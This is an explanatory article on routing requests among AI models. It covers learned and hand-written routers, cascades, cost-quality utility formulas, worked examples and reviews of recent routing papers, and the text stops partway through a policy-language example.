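# Learned or hand-written routing in AI systems: choosing models, workflows and how much to check

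## What a router decides and how its choices are scored

Model routing means choosing which of several AI models will answer each request. It exists because models differ far more in price than in quality on everyday requests. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses an illustrative price list on which the top tier of large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind chatbots) costs about 25 times as much per token as the smallest tier. Providers bill by the token, which is a word fragment. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) tested eight models on 100 school mathematics word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Llama 3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on one graphics card, solved 78% of them. The rest needed models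 that cost up to 100 times as much per problem.

A *routing policy* is the rule, written or learned, that sends a request or a step to a model, a workflow or a check. Engineers fit a *learned router* to data on how models performed, which answers users preferred, or what reward the system earned. In a *hand-written policy*, people set the conditions and thresholds explicitly, for example by sending code questions to one model and translation requests to another. People disagree about which kind should run a system with several models. Much of the disagreement is about how terms are defined and results are calculated, so this section starts with the definitions and calculations.

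### Three decisions and when they fall

The most familiar routing decision is which model to use. The router picks from a set of models called the *model pool*. *Doing More with Less*, a June 2026 survey by Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, defines a router more broadly, as a component that receives text and decides which candidate to invoke next, where a candidate may be an LLM or an entire workflow.

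That adds a second decision, which *composition* to use. A composition is an arrangement of models, tools and checks that produces one result. For example, it might consist of a search step, a model that drafts an answer from the results, and a second model that edits the draft. Gravara and colleagues separate a composition's topology (which component passes its output to which) from its configuration (which model fills each role, and with what settings). Two systems with the same topology can still differ in accuracy, delay and cost. In a *fixed workflow*, engineers set the sequence of model calls, tools and checks before the request arrives. An *orchestrator* is a model that plans the composition after the request arrives and delegates its steps to other models.

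The remaining decision is *verification depth*, or how much checking an output gets, from none to repeated checks by strong verifiers or people. A verifier may be a program that runs tests on generated code, or another model that compares an answer with acceptance criteria and requests a new attempt if the answer doesn't meet them. Money spent on checking can't be spent on a stronger model. Gravara and colleagues point out that repeated sampling and checking may let a smaller model make up some of the difference in quality.

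A policy can make any of these decisions early or late, and *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) sorts systems partly by this timing. Before any answer exists, the policy can use only the request and whatever its owner has recorded about the models, such as price and speciality. Deciding then is quick because no model has to write anything first, but nothing catches a misjudged request. After a first answer, the policy can use that answer as evidence too. A *cascade*, for example, tries a cheaper model first and passes the request to a stronger one if the answer looks inadequate. Other systems choose again at each step, skipping or reordering models based on the output so far. Later decisions draw on better evidence, but the operator has already spent more by then.

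"Routing" can also refer to a process inside a single model. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a small gating layer picks a few subnetworks, called "experts", to process each token. Developers train the gate and the experts together, the set of experts stays the same after training, and the gate's choices are hidden from applications that call the model. The routers discussed here sit outside the models. They can account for price, delay or an outage, and their owners can add or drop models.

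### Where the ideas come from

The routing problem is older than language models. Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a Purdue University report published in 1976, asked in general terms which of several algorithms for a problem will do best on a particular instance. If the algorithms are models and the instance is a request, this is routing before any model has answered. The idea behind the cascade comes from pattern recognition. Chow (1957), who worked on character recognition, assigned separate weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, where the system declines to read a character. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described the optimum rejection rule, which is to reject whenever the probability of the best guess falls below a set threshold. A cascade uses this reject option but sends the rejected request to a stronger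 model. It also inherits a weakness of Chow's rule. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the probability estimates contain errors, as every router's estimates do.

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) describes a cascade that calls up to three commercial language models in a set order. A small language model, trained to predict whether an answer is correct, scores each answer between 0 and 1. If the score clears that step's threshold, the user gets the answer; otherwise the cascade calls the next model. An optimiser picks the list of models and the thresholds to maximise accuracy within an average budget set by the user. In one test, the system had to identify the direction of the gold price from financial headlines, with the budget set at a fifth of GPT-4's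 cost. The optimiser chose GPT-J, then J1-L, then GPT-4, with thresholds of 0.96 and 0.37 for the first two. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because, on about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a cheaper model was right. The prices date from March 2023, but the design is still of interest.

### Learned and fixed are ends of a scale

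That cascade is fixed in the sense that every headline goes to GPT-J first, but Chen and colleagues learned the order and the thresholds from training examples. A company that sends everything to one model has presumably also used data, by comparing several models on a test once before choosing its default.

Every learned router contains parts that someone set by hand. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, split most routers into a trained predictor, which scores each model's chance of answering the request correctly, and a selector, which picks the model with the highest score. Varangot-Reille and colleagues formally define the router's objective as maximising a quality score minus λ times cost, subject to a budget. The operator sets λ and the budget, and also decides what counts as cost (money, delay, energy) and what counts as quality (a match with a known answer,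 a user's preference, another model's rating). Moslem and Kelleher note that many systems openly combine learned and hand-set parts, with a trained classifier for the first choice and a plain threshold for escalation. Asking which parts of a system someone fitted, and to what data, is therefore more informative than asking whether the whole system is "learned".

### The score and the baselines

Lu and colleagues put quality and price on one scale. For a given request and a given model,

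U = (1 − λ) × predicted correctness − λ × normalised cost

Predicted correctness is the estimated chance, from 0 to 1, that the model will get this request right. Normalised cost is the price of the call, rescaled to be comparable. The weight λ runs from 0, where the router ignores price, to 1, where it picks the cheapest model regardless of predicted correctness.

Suppose a cheap model costs 1 unit per request and a strong model costs 10. Dividing both by 10 gives normalised costs of 0.1 and 1. At λ = 0.1, the router chooses the strong model whenever that model's predicted correctness exceeds the cheap model's by more than 10 percentage points. For an easy request, with predictions of 0.95 for the cheap model and 0.96 for the strong one, the scores are 0.845 and 0.764, so the router chooses the cheap model. If the predictions are 0.2 and 0.8, the scores are 0.17 and 0.62, and it chooses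 the strong model. The same formula can also be used to score a whole policy afterwards, by replacing predicted correctness with actual correctness and averaging over all requests.

A router's score needs reference points to compare it with. *Random choice* sends a set share of requests to each model without looking at what the requests contain. The *best single model* baseline sends every request to the model with the highest average score. The *oracle* is an unattainable upper bound, the score a router would get if it always knew which model answers each request correctly. It depends only on the requests and the pool of models, and researchers compute it from labels that a working router doesn't have.

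### One hundred requests

Suppose 100 requests arrive. The cheap model solves 70 of them. The strong model solves 87: 63 of the cheap model's 70 successes and 24 of its 30 failures. (So the strong model fails on 7 requests that the cheap one gets right, which is the effect that helped FrugalGPT.)

Always using the strong model gets 87 right for 1,000 units. The oracle uses the cheap model for the 70 it can solve and the 6 that neither model can, and the strong model for the 24 that only it can solve. This gets 94 right for 70 + 6 + 240 = 316 units.

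An imperfect router might send the strong model 20 of the 30 requests the cheap model would fail and, by mistake, 20 of the 70 it would get right. At its usual rates, the strong model gets 16 of the first group and 18 of the second right. With the 50 requests the cheap model still handles correctly, the total is 84 right, at a cost of 400 + 60 = 460 units. Sending the strong model 40 requests at random costs the same but gets about 77 right in total.

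| Policy | Right, of 100 | Cost in units | U at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cheap | 70 | 100 | 0.62 |
| Random, 40 sent up | about 77 | 460 | 0.65 |
| Always strong (best single model) | 87 | 1,000 | 0.68 |
| Router | 84 | 460 | 0.71 |
| Oracle | 94 | 316 | 0.81 |

The router beats random choice by 7 requests, so it has learned something about which requests are hard. It is less accurate than the best single model but costs less, and λ determines which of those matters more. Here the router scores above both single-model policies only when λ is between about 0.05 and 0.28. Below that range the strong model alone scores higher, and above it the cheap model alone does. Retuning the router for each λ could widen the range, but a claim that a router "wins" still means little without a stated exchange rate between errors and money.

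A router beats random choice by telling requests apart. Elbakoury and colleagues call this ability discrimination and warn against confusing it with calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In their example, the cheap model is right 90% of the time and the strong one 99%, but the router can't distinguish between requests. It predicts 0.90 for the cheap model every time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Yet it must send 88.9% of requests to the strong model to reach 98% accuracy overall. If the strong model costs 25 times as much as the cheap one, this reduces the bill by a factor of only 1.12 compared with sending every request to the strong model.

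### What a cascade adds to the bill

A cascade would send the same 100 requests to the cheap model first, which costs 100 units, and escalating 40 of them to the strong model would add 400. If those were the same 40 requests that the router sent to the strong model, the cascade would also get 84 right, but for 500 units instead of 460. The extra 40 units are the cost of the cheap model's discarded answers. With a flawless checker, the cascade would escalate all 30 of the cheap model's failures and get 94 right for 400 units. That is still more than the oracle costs, because it includes 24 discarded answers from the cheap model and 6 calls to the strong model that fail anyway.

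In return, the cascade sees an answer before it decides. Suppose this lets it catch 25 of the 30 failures while escalating only 10 successes by mistake. It then gets 89 right and uses 450 units, which is better than the router on both measures. How much an answer reveals about its correctness varies by task and has to be measured. Generated code, for example, can be checked with a test suite, unlike an essay.

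A cascade stops saving money when too many requests escalate. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much as the strong one, the cascade saves money as long as fewer than 90 of the 100 requests escalate. If the cheap model costs half as much, the limit falls to 50. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) criticizes cascades under strict budgets for this reason, since small models often fail on complex tasks and each escalation requires a complete pass through the large model. Checking answers also adds to the cost. FrugalGPT's scorer was tiny compared with the models it scored, but a checker that costs 2 units per answer would add 200 units to the 450 above. Users whose requests escalate also wait for two answers in sequence.

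### What an average hides

All these scores are averages, and so are the savings that vendors and researchers report. Elbakoury and colleagues give the standard formula for two models: if a share φ of requests goes to the expensive model, which costs ρ times as much as the cheap one, the bill shrinks by a factor of ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ). For the router above, that is 10 / 4.6, or about 2.2. The factor can never exceed ρ. The formula also treats all requests as equally long, but hard ones often run longer. In their illustration, 2% of requests go to the expensive model and the price ratio is 25, so the formula gives a factor of 16.9. If each of those requests uses 100 times as many tokens as each of the others, the actual factor is about 1.5.

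Quality targets can also mislead. If the strong model is 99% accurate, a target of retaining "95% of the strong model's quality" permits accuracy of 94.05%, which is almost six times the error rate. Moslem and Kelleher observe that sending an easy request to a strong model wastes money, while sending a hard one to a weak model risks a wrong answer, and that most methods combine both errors into one score.

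A router can meet an overall quality target while concentrating its errors on one type of question. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that answers 99% of traffic correctly but gets every question in the remaining 1%, all about medication interactions, wrong. A policy that sends everything to this model exactly meets a target of 99% of the strong model's quality. They propose setting a minimum quality for each segment of traffic, defined by language or use, and restricting routing where the strong model must answer. Both remedies require the operator to identify in advance which groups need protection, and the minimums also require it to measure quality within each group.

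## The case for learning the choice, and how learned routers are built

A person writing a routing rule by hand has to know which requests are hard, which model handles each kind well, and where to set the threshold between them. Advocates of learned routing think records of past performance supply this knowledge better than people do, and keep it more current. Measurements support part of their argument, but the rest is based on extrapolation from other fields or hopes about data that nobody has collected yet.

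### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for learned routing starts from the claim that models have complementary strengths. *Agentic Routing* (2026), a report by the developers of the agent system OpenSquilla, argues that one model is better at editing large code bases, another at finding evidence in long documents and another at mathematics, and that none leads on every measure once price and speed are included. The developers expect this to last because training a model for terse tool calls conflicts with training it for long reasoning. If they are right, a good router can outperform every model in its pool, as FrugalGPT's cascade did on headlines about gold.

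The newest large test goes against this claim. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, graded 26 models on 17 benchmarks. They fitted a Rasch model, which comes from educational testing and gives each test-taker one ability score and each question one difficulty score. They then fitted a version with several kinds of ability to see whether the models had different strengths or were just better or worse overall. They found too little specialisation for a router to exploit. Two well-chosen models, or three at most, came close to the best accuracy that any larger pool could reach by sending harder questions to stronger models. However, they tested single-turn requests, while the OpenSquilla developers are talking about agents that work through many steps, so the results don't directly contradict the developers' claim.

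Advocates also say that the best choice varies by request, and the evidence for this is good. It can be true even if one model is better at everything, since the better model may be worth its price only for some requests. Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, timed human experts on 753 search and coding tasks that took from a few seconds to an hour. They then ran four sizes of the Qwen3 model on the same tasks, at prices from $0.05 to $0.36 per million tokens. On tasks that took people six seconds or less, the smallest model reached 87% of the largest one's score in search and 92% in coding. On the longest tasks, it reached 25% and 17%. Any savings in tokens did not offset the largest model's higher price.

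These results support varying the choice, but not necessarily training a router to make it. Alazraki and colleagues reject trained routers as costly to train and too closely tied to one set of models. In their system, agents bid for each task with a short plan, and a scoring rule weighs each plan's expected value against its cost.

Nor is the right rule as obvious as "send the hardest requests to the strongest model". In the Rasch model, the gain from using a strong model with ability θ₁ instead of a weak one with ability θ₂, on a question of difficulty d, is

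gain = σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Take abilities of 2 and 0. At difficulty 1, the models succeed 73% and 27% of the time, so escalating gains 46 percentage points. At difficulty 5, they succeed about 5% and 1% of the time, and escalating gains 4 points, the same as on a very easy question. Wang and colleagues saw this in their data: escalating the second-hardest fifth of the questions gave 6.3 points more accuracy than escalating the hardest fifth. They regard this as a fault in how researchers score routers, since an operator may well want the strong model on the hardest problems. But someone who writes rules purely to maximise accuracy for the money would probably get this wrong without data.

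The evidence that hand-set thresholds transfer badly is more mixed. A threshold is set on a scale, such as a model's confidence, that can shift with the subject and the model. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) found that fixed signals, such as how much a small model's repeated answers vary, could not reliably predict which requests needed a larger model. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations partly separated these requests from the rest. According to *ReCal* (2026), heuristic routers and trained classifiers both performed unevenly across question-answering datasets. Routers trained by reward, the kind the paper proposes, gave steadier results.

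*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) provides a counterexample. It describes a simple rule that uses three measured features of a failed attempt to decide how to rescue it. The researchers fitted the rule's scaling on one family of models and applied it to another. In eight of nine cases, the rule did as well as it did with the target family's own scaling, within the margin of error. In the ninth, it fell 15.9 points short because the features varied more widely in the first family than in the second. So thresholds can fail in the way advocates describe, but they don't always. Extending the claim to a switch between commercial providers is extrapolation.

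The pace of change is another argument for learned routing. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2025) says that pools change constantly as providers release new models and retire old ones. It gives no count, but Wang and colleagues picked 20 models to cover the frontier in early June 2026 and had to add six more by mid-August. Pools do change fast, then, but none of these papers measures whether they change faster than people can rewrite rules. Editing one line of a rule takes minutes, whereas many learned routers need complete retraining when a model joins, according to *LLMRank* (2025). Fast change therefore favours only learned routers that can add a new model with little work.

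The last premise comes from the history of AI, where Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems. This helps at first, he argued, but general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually work better. His examples are Go, speech recognition, computer vision and chess, where deep search beat the world champion in 1997. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can scale this way.

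Sutton doesn't discuss routing in his essay, so applying it here is extrapolation, and I read it only as a reason to expect learning to do well eventually. He grants that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, and a routing policy may only have to last until the pool changes. The methods that won also kept improving as computation grew. A router fitted to a few thousand graded prompts is learned, but it doesn't have a comparable supply of data to keep improving from.

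### The widest version: one decision at every step

*Agentic Routing*, a proposal from OpenSquilla's developers, concerns agents, which are models that carry out a task in steps with the help of tools. The software around the model, called the *harness*, runs the tools, stores the history and checks results. The paper argues that the decision that picks a model at each step could also settle how to compress the history, which tools to offer, how long to deliberate, and what to verify or retry after a failure.

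The reason for joining these choices is that each affects the cost of the others. A cheap model that botches a file edit can cause retries, repairs and a longer history that every later call must read. The developers therefore want the router to minimise the expected value of

task loss + λ × total cost

over the whole task, where task loss is 1 minus the final score. The router's input is the full state of the harness, including recent tool errors, the results of checks and its own earlier choices. After a failed check, for instance, the next step may need a stronger model, even if the user's original request looked easy.

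Each decision also leaves a record of the state, the available models, the choice, the outcome and the cost. The developers describe a loop, which they call a data flywheel, in which these records train a better router, the better router cuts costs, and the same budget then pays for more tasks, which produce more records. They argue that the new router won't learn to repeat its predecessors' mistakes, because the training labels come from outcomes and a bad choice therefore becomes a negative example.

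That answer is only as reliable as the judgement of the outcome. In all three single-model cases that the report presents in detail, the strong baseline, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote that its search tool had returned little or nothing. The router had picked DeepSeek V4 Pro, which wrote a fuller answer and scored higher. In one case, about audio equipment for a studio in Mumbai, Opus declined to invent failure rates and scored 26, against 62 for DeepSeek. Part of such a gap may come from the search tool rather than the choice of model. If a judge rewards complete-looking answers over accurate ones, the flywheel will train routers to pick models whose answers look complete.

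The tests are much narrower than the proposal, because the developers held the harness fixed and varied only the choice of models. On PinchBench, a set of practical agent tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 94.33 inside OpenSquilla for $0.165 per task. The router, choosing between Opus and two cheaper models, scored 93.14 for $0.020 per task. The report's headline saving is larger because it compares the router with Opus running in a different harness. On DRACO, a benchmark of long research questions, the router cut the cost by 43% with almost no change in score.

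The report also tested groups of models whose drafts another model merges. A group the developers picked in advance scored 60.82 on DRACO for $0.377 per task, while the best group the router assembled scored 60.31 for $0.317.

The released router is partly hand-written. Deterministic filters and lightweight classifiers send trivial steps to cheap models, estimate what each remaining step requires and adjust for risk. A learned ranker built with LightGBM, a decision-tree library, then matches those remaining steps to models. So the joint decision about models, context, recovery and checking is still a proposal.

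Learning several choices together may be difficult because the router needs evidence about every combination. A router choosing among five models needs evidence about five options. If it also chooses among four ways to compress the history and three levels of checking, it needs evidence about 60 combinations. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) studied a smaller choice, between ways for models to collaborate. Its learned router kept improving on the training data while getting worse on held-out data, a sign of overfitting, and the routers in the study wrongly estimated how much escalation would add.

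### From graded answers to a choice

Routers that choose one model per request are much simpler, and most are built the same way. First, the builder collects a sample of requests, runs every model in the pool on each one and grades the answers. The grades form a table with a row for each request, a column for each model, and a 1 or 0 in each cell. This gets expensive quickly. Wang and colleagues had 2,508 training requests and 26 models, so they had about 65,000 answers to pay for and grade. Grading is easy when there is a known answer. For open-ended professional tasks, they had to use another model to score each answer against a detailed rubric.

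Next, the builder converts each request into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together. Jitkrittum and colleagues at Google used a ready-made model that produces 768 numbers per request. They also mention using a list of yes-or-no attributes instead, such as whether the request needs several steps of reasoning or has a single correct answer. These attributes contain less information about each request, but they make the router less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample. *LLMRank* builds its router on similar readable features, partly so that people can see why the router made a choice.

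The predictor works from this embedding, and the selector then makes the choice. Jitkrittum and colleagues' selector picks the model with the lowest value of

predicted error + λ × cost

They prove that this rule gives the lowest average error for a given average budget if the error probabilities are exact and a mild technical condition holds. The rule is the utility U from the previous section in another form. A weight of λ in U corresponds to λ / (1 − λ) here, so 0.5 becomes 1 and 0.1 becomes about 0.11.

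The proof doesn't show how to get good error estimates, which is most of the work. The cost term, which also needs care, can be either a model's average cost per answer or a predicted cost for the request at hand. The predicted cost, though seemingly more precise, steers a router toward the strong model when the answer will be short and therefore cheap, even though the requests with longer answers tended to be the harder ones in Wang and colleagues' data.

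### A nearest-neighbour choice

The simplest predictor needs no training. A *nearest-neighbour router* finds the stored requests whose embeddings are closest to that of the new request. The share of these that a model answered correctly is its predicted correctness on the new request.

Suppose the router looks at five neighbours. The cheap model was right on 3 of them and the strong one on 4, so the predictions are 0.6 and 0.8. With normalised costs of 0.1 and 1, the utilities at two values of λ are:

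| Model | Right, of 5 | Normalised cost | U at λ = 0.5 | U at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Strong | 4 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.62 |

At λ = 0.5, the cheap model's utility is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, well above the strong model's. At λ = 0.1, the strong model has the higher utility. The choice switches at a λ of about 0.18.

People still set λ, since the stored results don't show whether 20 percentage points are worth ten times the price. They also choose the embedding and the number of neighbours, and both choices affect the routing. With five neighbours, predictions can only move in steps of 20 points. If the strong model had missed one more of the five, the two predictions would be equal and the cheap model would be chosen at any λ above zero, so a single grading error can reverse the decision. Using 50 neighbours would reduce the steps to 2 points, but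 it would also include requests less similar to the new one.

Nearest-neighbour routers are easy to update, because new evidence only has to be added as rows. It is also easy to overstate their accuracy by testing them on stored requests, since each request's nearest neighbour is then itself and the router just looks up the answer. *TwinRouterBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual steps in agent tasks, labels its nearest-neighbour score an "in-sample" upper bound. The score is therefore no evidence that learning beat the rules, even though the nearest-neighbour router chose exactly the right tier of model on 79% of steps, against 61% and 12% for two rule-based routers.

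### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier compresses its examples into parameters, so it doesn't have to search them for every request as a nearest-neighbour router does. In the simplest design, each model has one weight for every number in the embedding. The router multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products to get the model's predicted error. Training adjusts the weights until these predictions match the graded table as closely as possible.

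Moslem and Kelleher describe several other designs that also represent each model as a list of numbers and score how well it matches the request. RouterDC trains its encoder to place a request closer to the models that answered it correctly and further from the others. Like the work of Wang and colleagues, IRT-Router uses ideas from educational testing. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each request, which makes its choices easier to explain.

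Builders also have to decide what the classifier should predict. A small model's uncertainty helps predict whether that model will fail, but it doesn't directly indicate whether a larger one would succeed, and escalation is only worthwhile if both are true. RouteLMT, a router for machine translation that Moslem and Kelleher cover, therefore predicts how much the large model would improve on the small one. The classifier in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* similarly predicts the need to escalate, using the middle layers of the small model. This requires access to the model's internals, which commercial providers usually don't give.

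A classifier can score well in training and still learn very little about individual requests. *LLMRank* finds that many learned routers end up sending most traffic to whichever single model does best at a given cost. One should expect this if the embedding captures a lot about the topic and little about the difficulty. The predictions for each model then stay close to its average, so the same model keeps being chosen. Wang and colleagues describe a related failure. If the maths questions in the training set happen to be hard, the router learns to send all maths to a strong model, including trivial sums. None of the commercial routers they tested did better than a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same cost.

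### Preferences in place of grades

Many requests, such as those for a poem or advice, have no single correct answer, but people can say which of two responses they prefer. *RouteLLM* (2024) is the best-known early router built on such comparisons. It estimates the probability that people would prefer a strong model's answer to a weak model's, and sends the request to the strong model if that probability is above a threshold. The operator sets the threshold, which plays the same role as λ.

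The training data, as *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) describes them, consisted of 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two models, and 120,000 synthetic examples. RouteLLM's developers tried four designs on this data:

- a ranking that gives more weight to votes on similar requests, using the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in strength between two players into a probability of winning
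- matrix factorisation, which represents requests and models as short lists of numbers and scores how well they match
- a classifier built on BERT, a small language model
- a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained to predict the winner

Moslem and Kelleher report that labels from a model acting as judge improved the routers substantially. On MT Bench, a set of conversation tasks, matrix factorisation and the Llama-based router did well with the added labels, and matrix factorisation was the cheapest to run. So the largest router had no clear advantage.

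Votes are plentiful and come from real users, but they measure preference rather than correctness. When both answers are wrong, one can still win. A router trained on votes may then pay for the strong model because users prefer its wrong answer, or choose the weak model for the same reason. Moslem and Kelleher mention one remedy, Meta-Router, which corrects the bias in votes with a smaller set of reliable labels.

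### Learning only from the model that answered

Once a router is in service, the full table of grades stops growing, because each request goes to only one model and the operator never finds out how the others would have done. Researchers call this *bandit feedback*, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler learns only about the machine he plays.

*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a router under this restriction. The router receives an embedding of the request and two weights, one for quality and one for cost, which add up to 1. It computes a probability for each model, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and receives only that model's result. The reward is the utility U again, with the cost weight as λ and the actual quality score in place of predicted correctness. The cost is the price divided by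 a fixed limit, capped at 1. With equal weights, a correct answer at half the limit earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a wrong one at the same price earns −0.25. If the average reward in the batch is 0.10, the correct answer makes the router more likely to pick this model again for similar requests, and the wrong one makes it less likely. An extra term in the training objective rewards the router for spreading its choices, so that it keeps trying models it would otherwise abandon.

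Because the two weights vary at random during training, a single router learns to handle every trade-off between them, and the operator can change the trade-off for each request without retraining. Raising the cost weight from 0.2 to 0.8 cut the average cost by about four fifths, while scores declined gradually.

However, Wei and colleagues simulated the restriction. Their benchmark logs contained every model's results, and they hid all but the chosen model's. They showed that a router can learn from partial results if those results are accurate. A live service has to collect its own quality scores, and users rarely grade answers. Some systems that Moslem and Kelleher survey use a simple good-or-bad signal from users, or treat a repeated request as a sign of dissatisfaction. Trying out models also means that some users will get an answer from a model that the router expects to do worse.

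An operator with old logs can try to learn from those instead, but the previous policy's choices bias them. If that policy sent its hardest requests to the strong model, the strong model will look worse in the logs than it is. The usual correction is to give more weight to rare choices. If the old policy sent one in ten requests of some kind to the strong model, each of those results counts ten times. This correction can't help with kinds of request that the old policy never sent to the strong model, because there are no results to reweight. *Agentic Routing* relies on this kind of correction for its flywheel, so its records include the probability of each choice, and the developers plan to rerun some steps with other models.

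### Adding a model the router has never seen

All of these designs have trouble when a provider releases a new model. A classifier has no weights for it, and the graded table has no column. Jitkrittum and colleagues get round this by describing each model through its results on a fixed set of sample prompts. Their method, UniRoute, works like this:

1. Collect a large number of prompts without grading anything, and group them into clusters by embedding.
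2. Take a small set of prompts with known answers, and assign each one to its nearest cluster.
3. Run the new model on the small set, and record its error rate in each cluster.
4. When a request arrives, find its cluster, and choose the model with the lowest sum of error rate in that cluster and λ × cost.

Suppose there are three clusters, which turn out to hold mostly code, translation and arithmetic. A new model gets 10% of the sample prompts wrong in the first cluster, 30% in the second and 50% in the third. Its description is (0.1, 0.3, 0.5), and the router can start sending it code questions the same day, without any retraining. If the model's price changes, the operator changes one number. In a second version of the method, a trained model assigns requests to clusters, and a request can belong partly to several.

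Jitkrittum and colleagues split the models in each dataset into two groups, built the router with one group and tested it on the other. In the largest dataset, which held 112 models, the router had to choose among more than 30 that were not used to build it. Moslem and Kelleher list other routers that can choose among new models. Some also use results on sample prompts, while Router-R1 relies on simple descriptions such as price and speed.

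This is the best reply to the complaint that learned routers go stale, though someone still needs to keep a set of sample prompts that resembles the real traffic. How well it works also depends heavily on the clusters. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the loss from using clusters is no greater than the largest gap, on average, between a model's error rate in a cluster and its true chance of error on the request. With a single cluster, the router ignores the request and always picks the same model for a given λ. With too many clusters, each error rate is estimated from only a few prompts. If the arithmetic cluster mixes simple sums with olympiad problems, the new model's 50% doesn't reflect its performance on either kind.

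## The case for routes written by hand

A hand-written policy can go into service without any sample prompts with known answers. An engineer who knows that refund requests need the refund tool can write that rule before the system has served any customers. Even UniRoute, a learned router that adds a new model without retraining, needs such prompts.

A team can also test a hand-written routing policy before release by listing some requests, writing down where each should go, and rerunning the list whenever the policy changes. If a request still goes to the wrong model, somebody can find the line responsible, whereas no single line accounts for a trained classifier's choice. Version control then shows who wrote the faulty line and when.

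Fixed workflows extend these advantages to whole compositions. According to Anthropic's undated white paper *Building Effective AI Agents*, a team can map the entire process, estimate its cost and debug it stage by stage. Microsoft adds that a workflow can require a person's approval at set points and resume from its last saved state after a failure. *Building Effective AI Agents* also acknowledges that fixed workflows handle unplanned cases badly. Zhou and Chan (2026) similarly concede in *ORCH* that routing rules, though interpretable, are slow to write and hard to adapt to new kinds of task.

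All this predictability concerns the route. The same request will reach the same model every time, but the model may still answer it differently.

### A table from task type to model

The simplest hand-written policy is a table. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* gives the example of sending general questions, refund requests and technical problems to different prompts and tools, and the white paper recommends light models for form-filling work and the most capable ones for complex financial analysis. A company following this advice might write:

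| Type of task | Route |
|---|---|
| Extract data from a form | Small model |
| General support question | Small model |
| Refund request | Small model with the refund tool |
| Complex financial analysis | Strongest model |
| Anything else | Strongest model |

The last row applies to any request the team didn't foresee. Sending these requests to the strongest model costs more, but that is usually better than answering them wrongly.

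The table works best when the application already has the task type, for instance when the customer clicked "request a refund". Otherwise a classifier has to infer the type from the text, and its mistakes send tasks down the wrong route. Anthropic therefore recommends this kind of routing only where the categories are distinct and software can classify requests accurately. Even then, the table treats all tasks of one type alike, so a financial analysis of a single ratio takes the same route as an analysis of an entire merger.

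### Routing by phase of work

An agent's task changes character as it goes along, so a rule can look at what the agent is doing instead of what the user asked for. Khalil, in *Subtask-Specific Routing*, describes an experimental router of this kind for coding agents. Khalil works for LiteLLM, a company whose gateway software passes requests from applications to models from many providers. The router works in three steps:

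1. It sorts every tool call the agent has made so far into exploring (searching and reading files), implementing (changing files) or verifying (running tests).
2. It switches to a new phase only after two consecutive calls of that kind, so a quick look at a file in the middle of an edit changes nothing.
3. It picks the model for that phase: DeepSeek V4 Flash for exploring, Claude Opus 5 for implementing and Claude Haiku 4.5 for verifying. Claude Sonnet 5 handles the opening turns, before there is a phase to detect.

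This takes less than a millisecond and needs no extra model call. The rule is also short enough that a reader can spot an oddity in it. The router switches to Opus only after two edits. If the agent makes one call per turn, the cheap model used for exploration must also write the first two edits that follow, although Khalil's reason for using Opus is that edits need the hardest reasoning.

The router and Opus alone both solved all nine tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The router cost $1.51 in total, 46% less than the $2.82 for Opus alone. It took 205 turns and Opus took 112, but most of the router's turns were very cheap.

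The scores are equal because the comparison covers only the nine tasks, out of 12, that both set-ups solved. The router spent $3.12 on all 12 tasks, including $1.61 on the other three, which is more than it spent on the nine. Khalil doesn't report what Opus spent on those three, or which set-up failed on them. Khalil also didn't test a single mid-priced model, which might have solved the same nine bugs for less. Khalil calls the sample small and says that the phases will need work for agents with unfamiliar tools. The result is promising for such a cheap rule, but so far it is only a vendor's demonstration.

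### A policy language with a compiler

As rules accumulate, they start to overlap, and a new rule can cancel an old one without anyone noticing. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy language whose compiler, the program that translates policies into a form other software can run, checks for such conflicts before release. Chen and Liu belong to the vLLM Semantic Router project, which developed the language. They report that it is already used to choose models in production, and they propose extending it to the steps an agent takes.

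A policy in this language declares a set of *signals*. Most of these are detectors that return a score between 0 and 1, and the policy sets a threshold for each. A decision tree then lists conditions in order of priority, and the first condition that holds determines the route. In one example, an agent wants to create a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking software bugs. These are the scores from the trace and the conditions in the policy:

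| Signal | Score | Condition |
|---|---|---|
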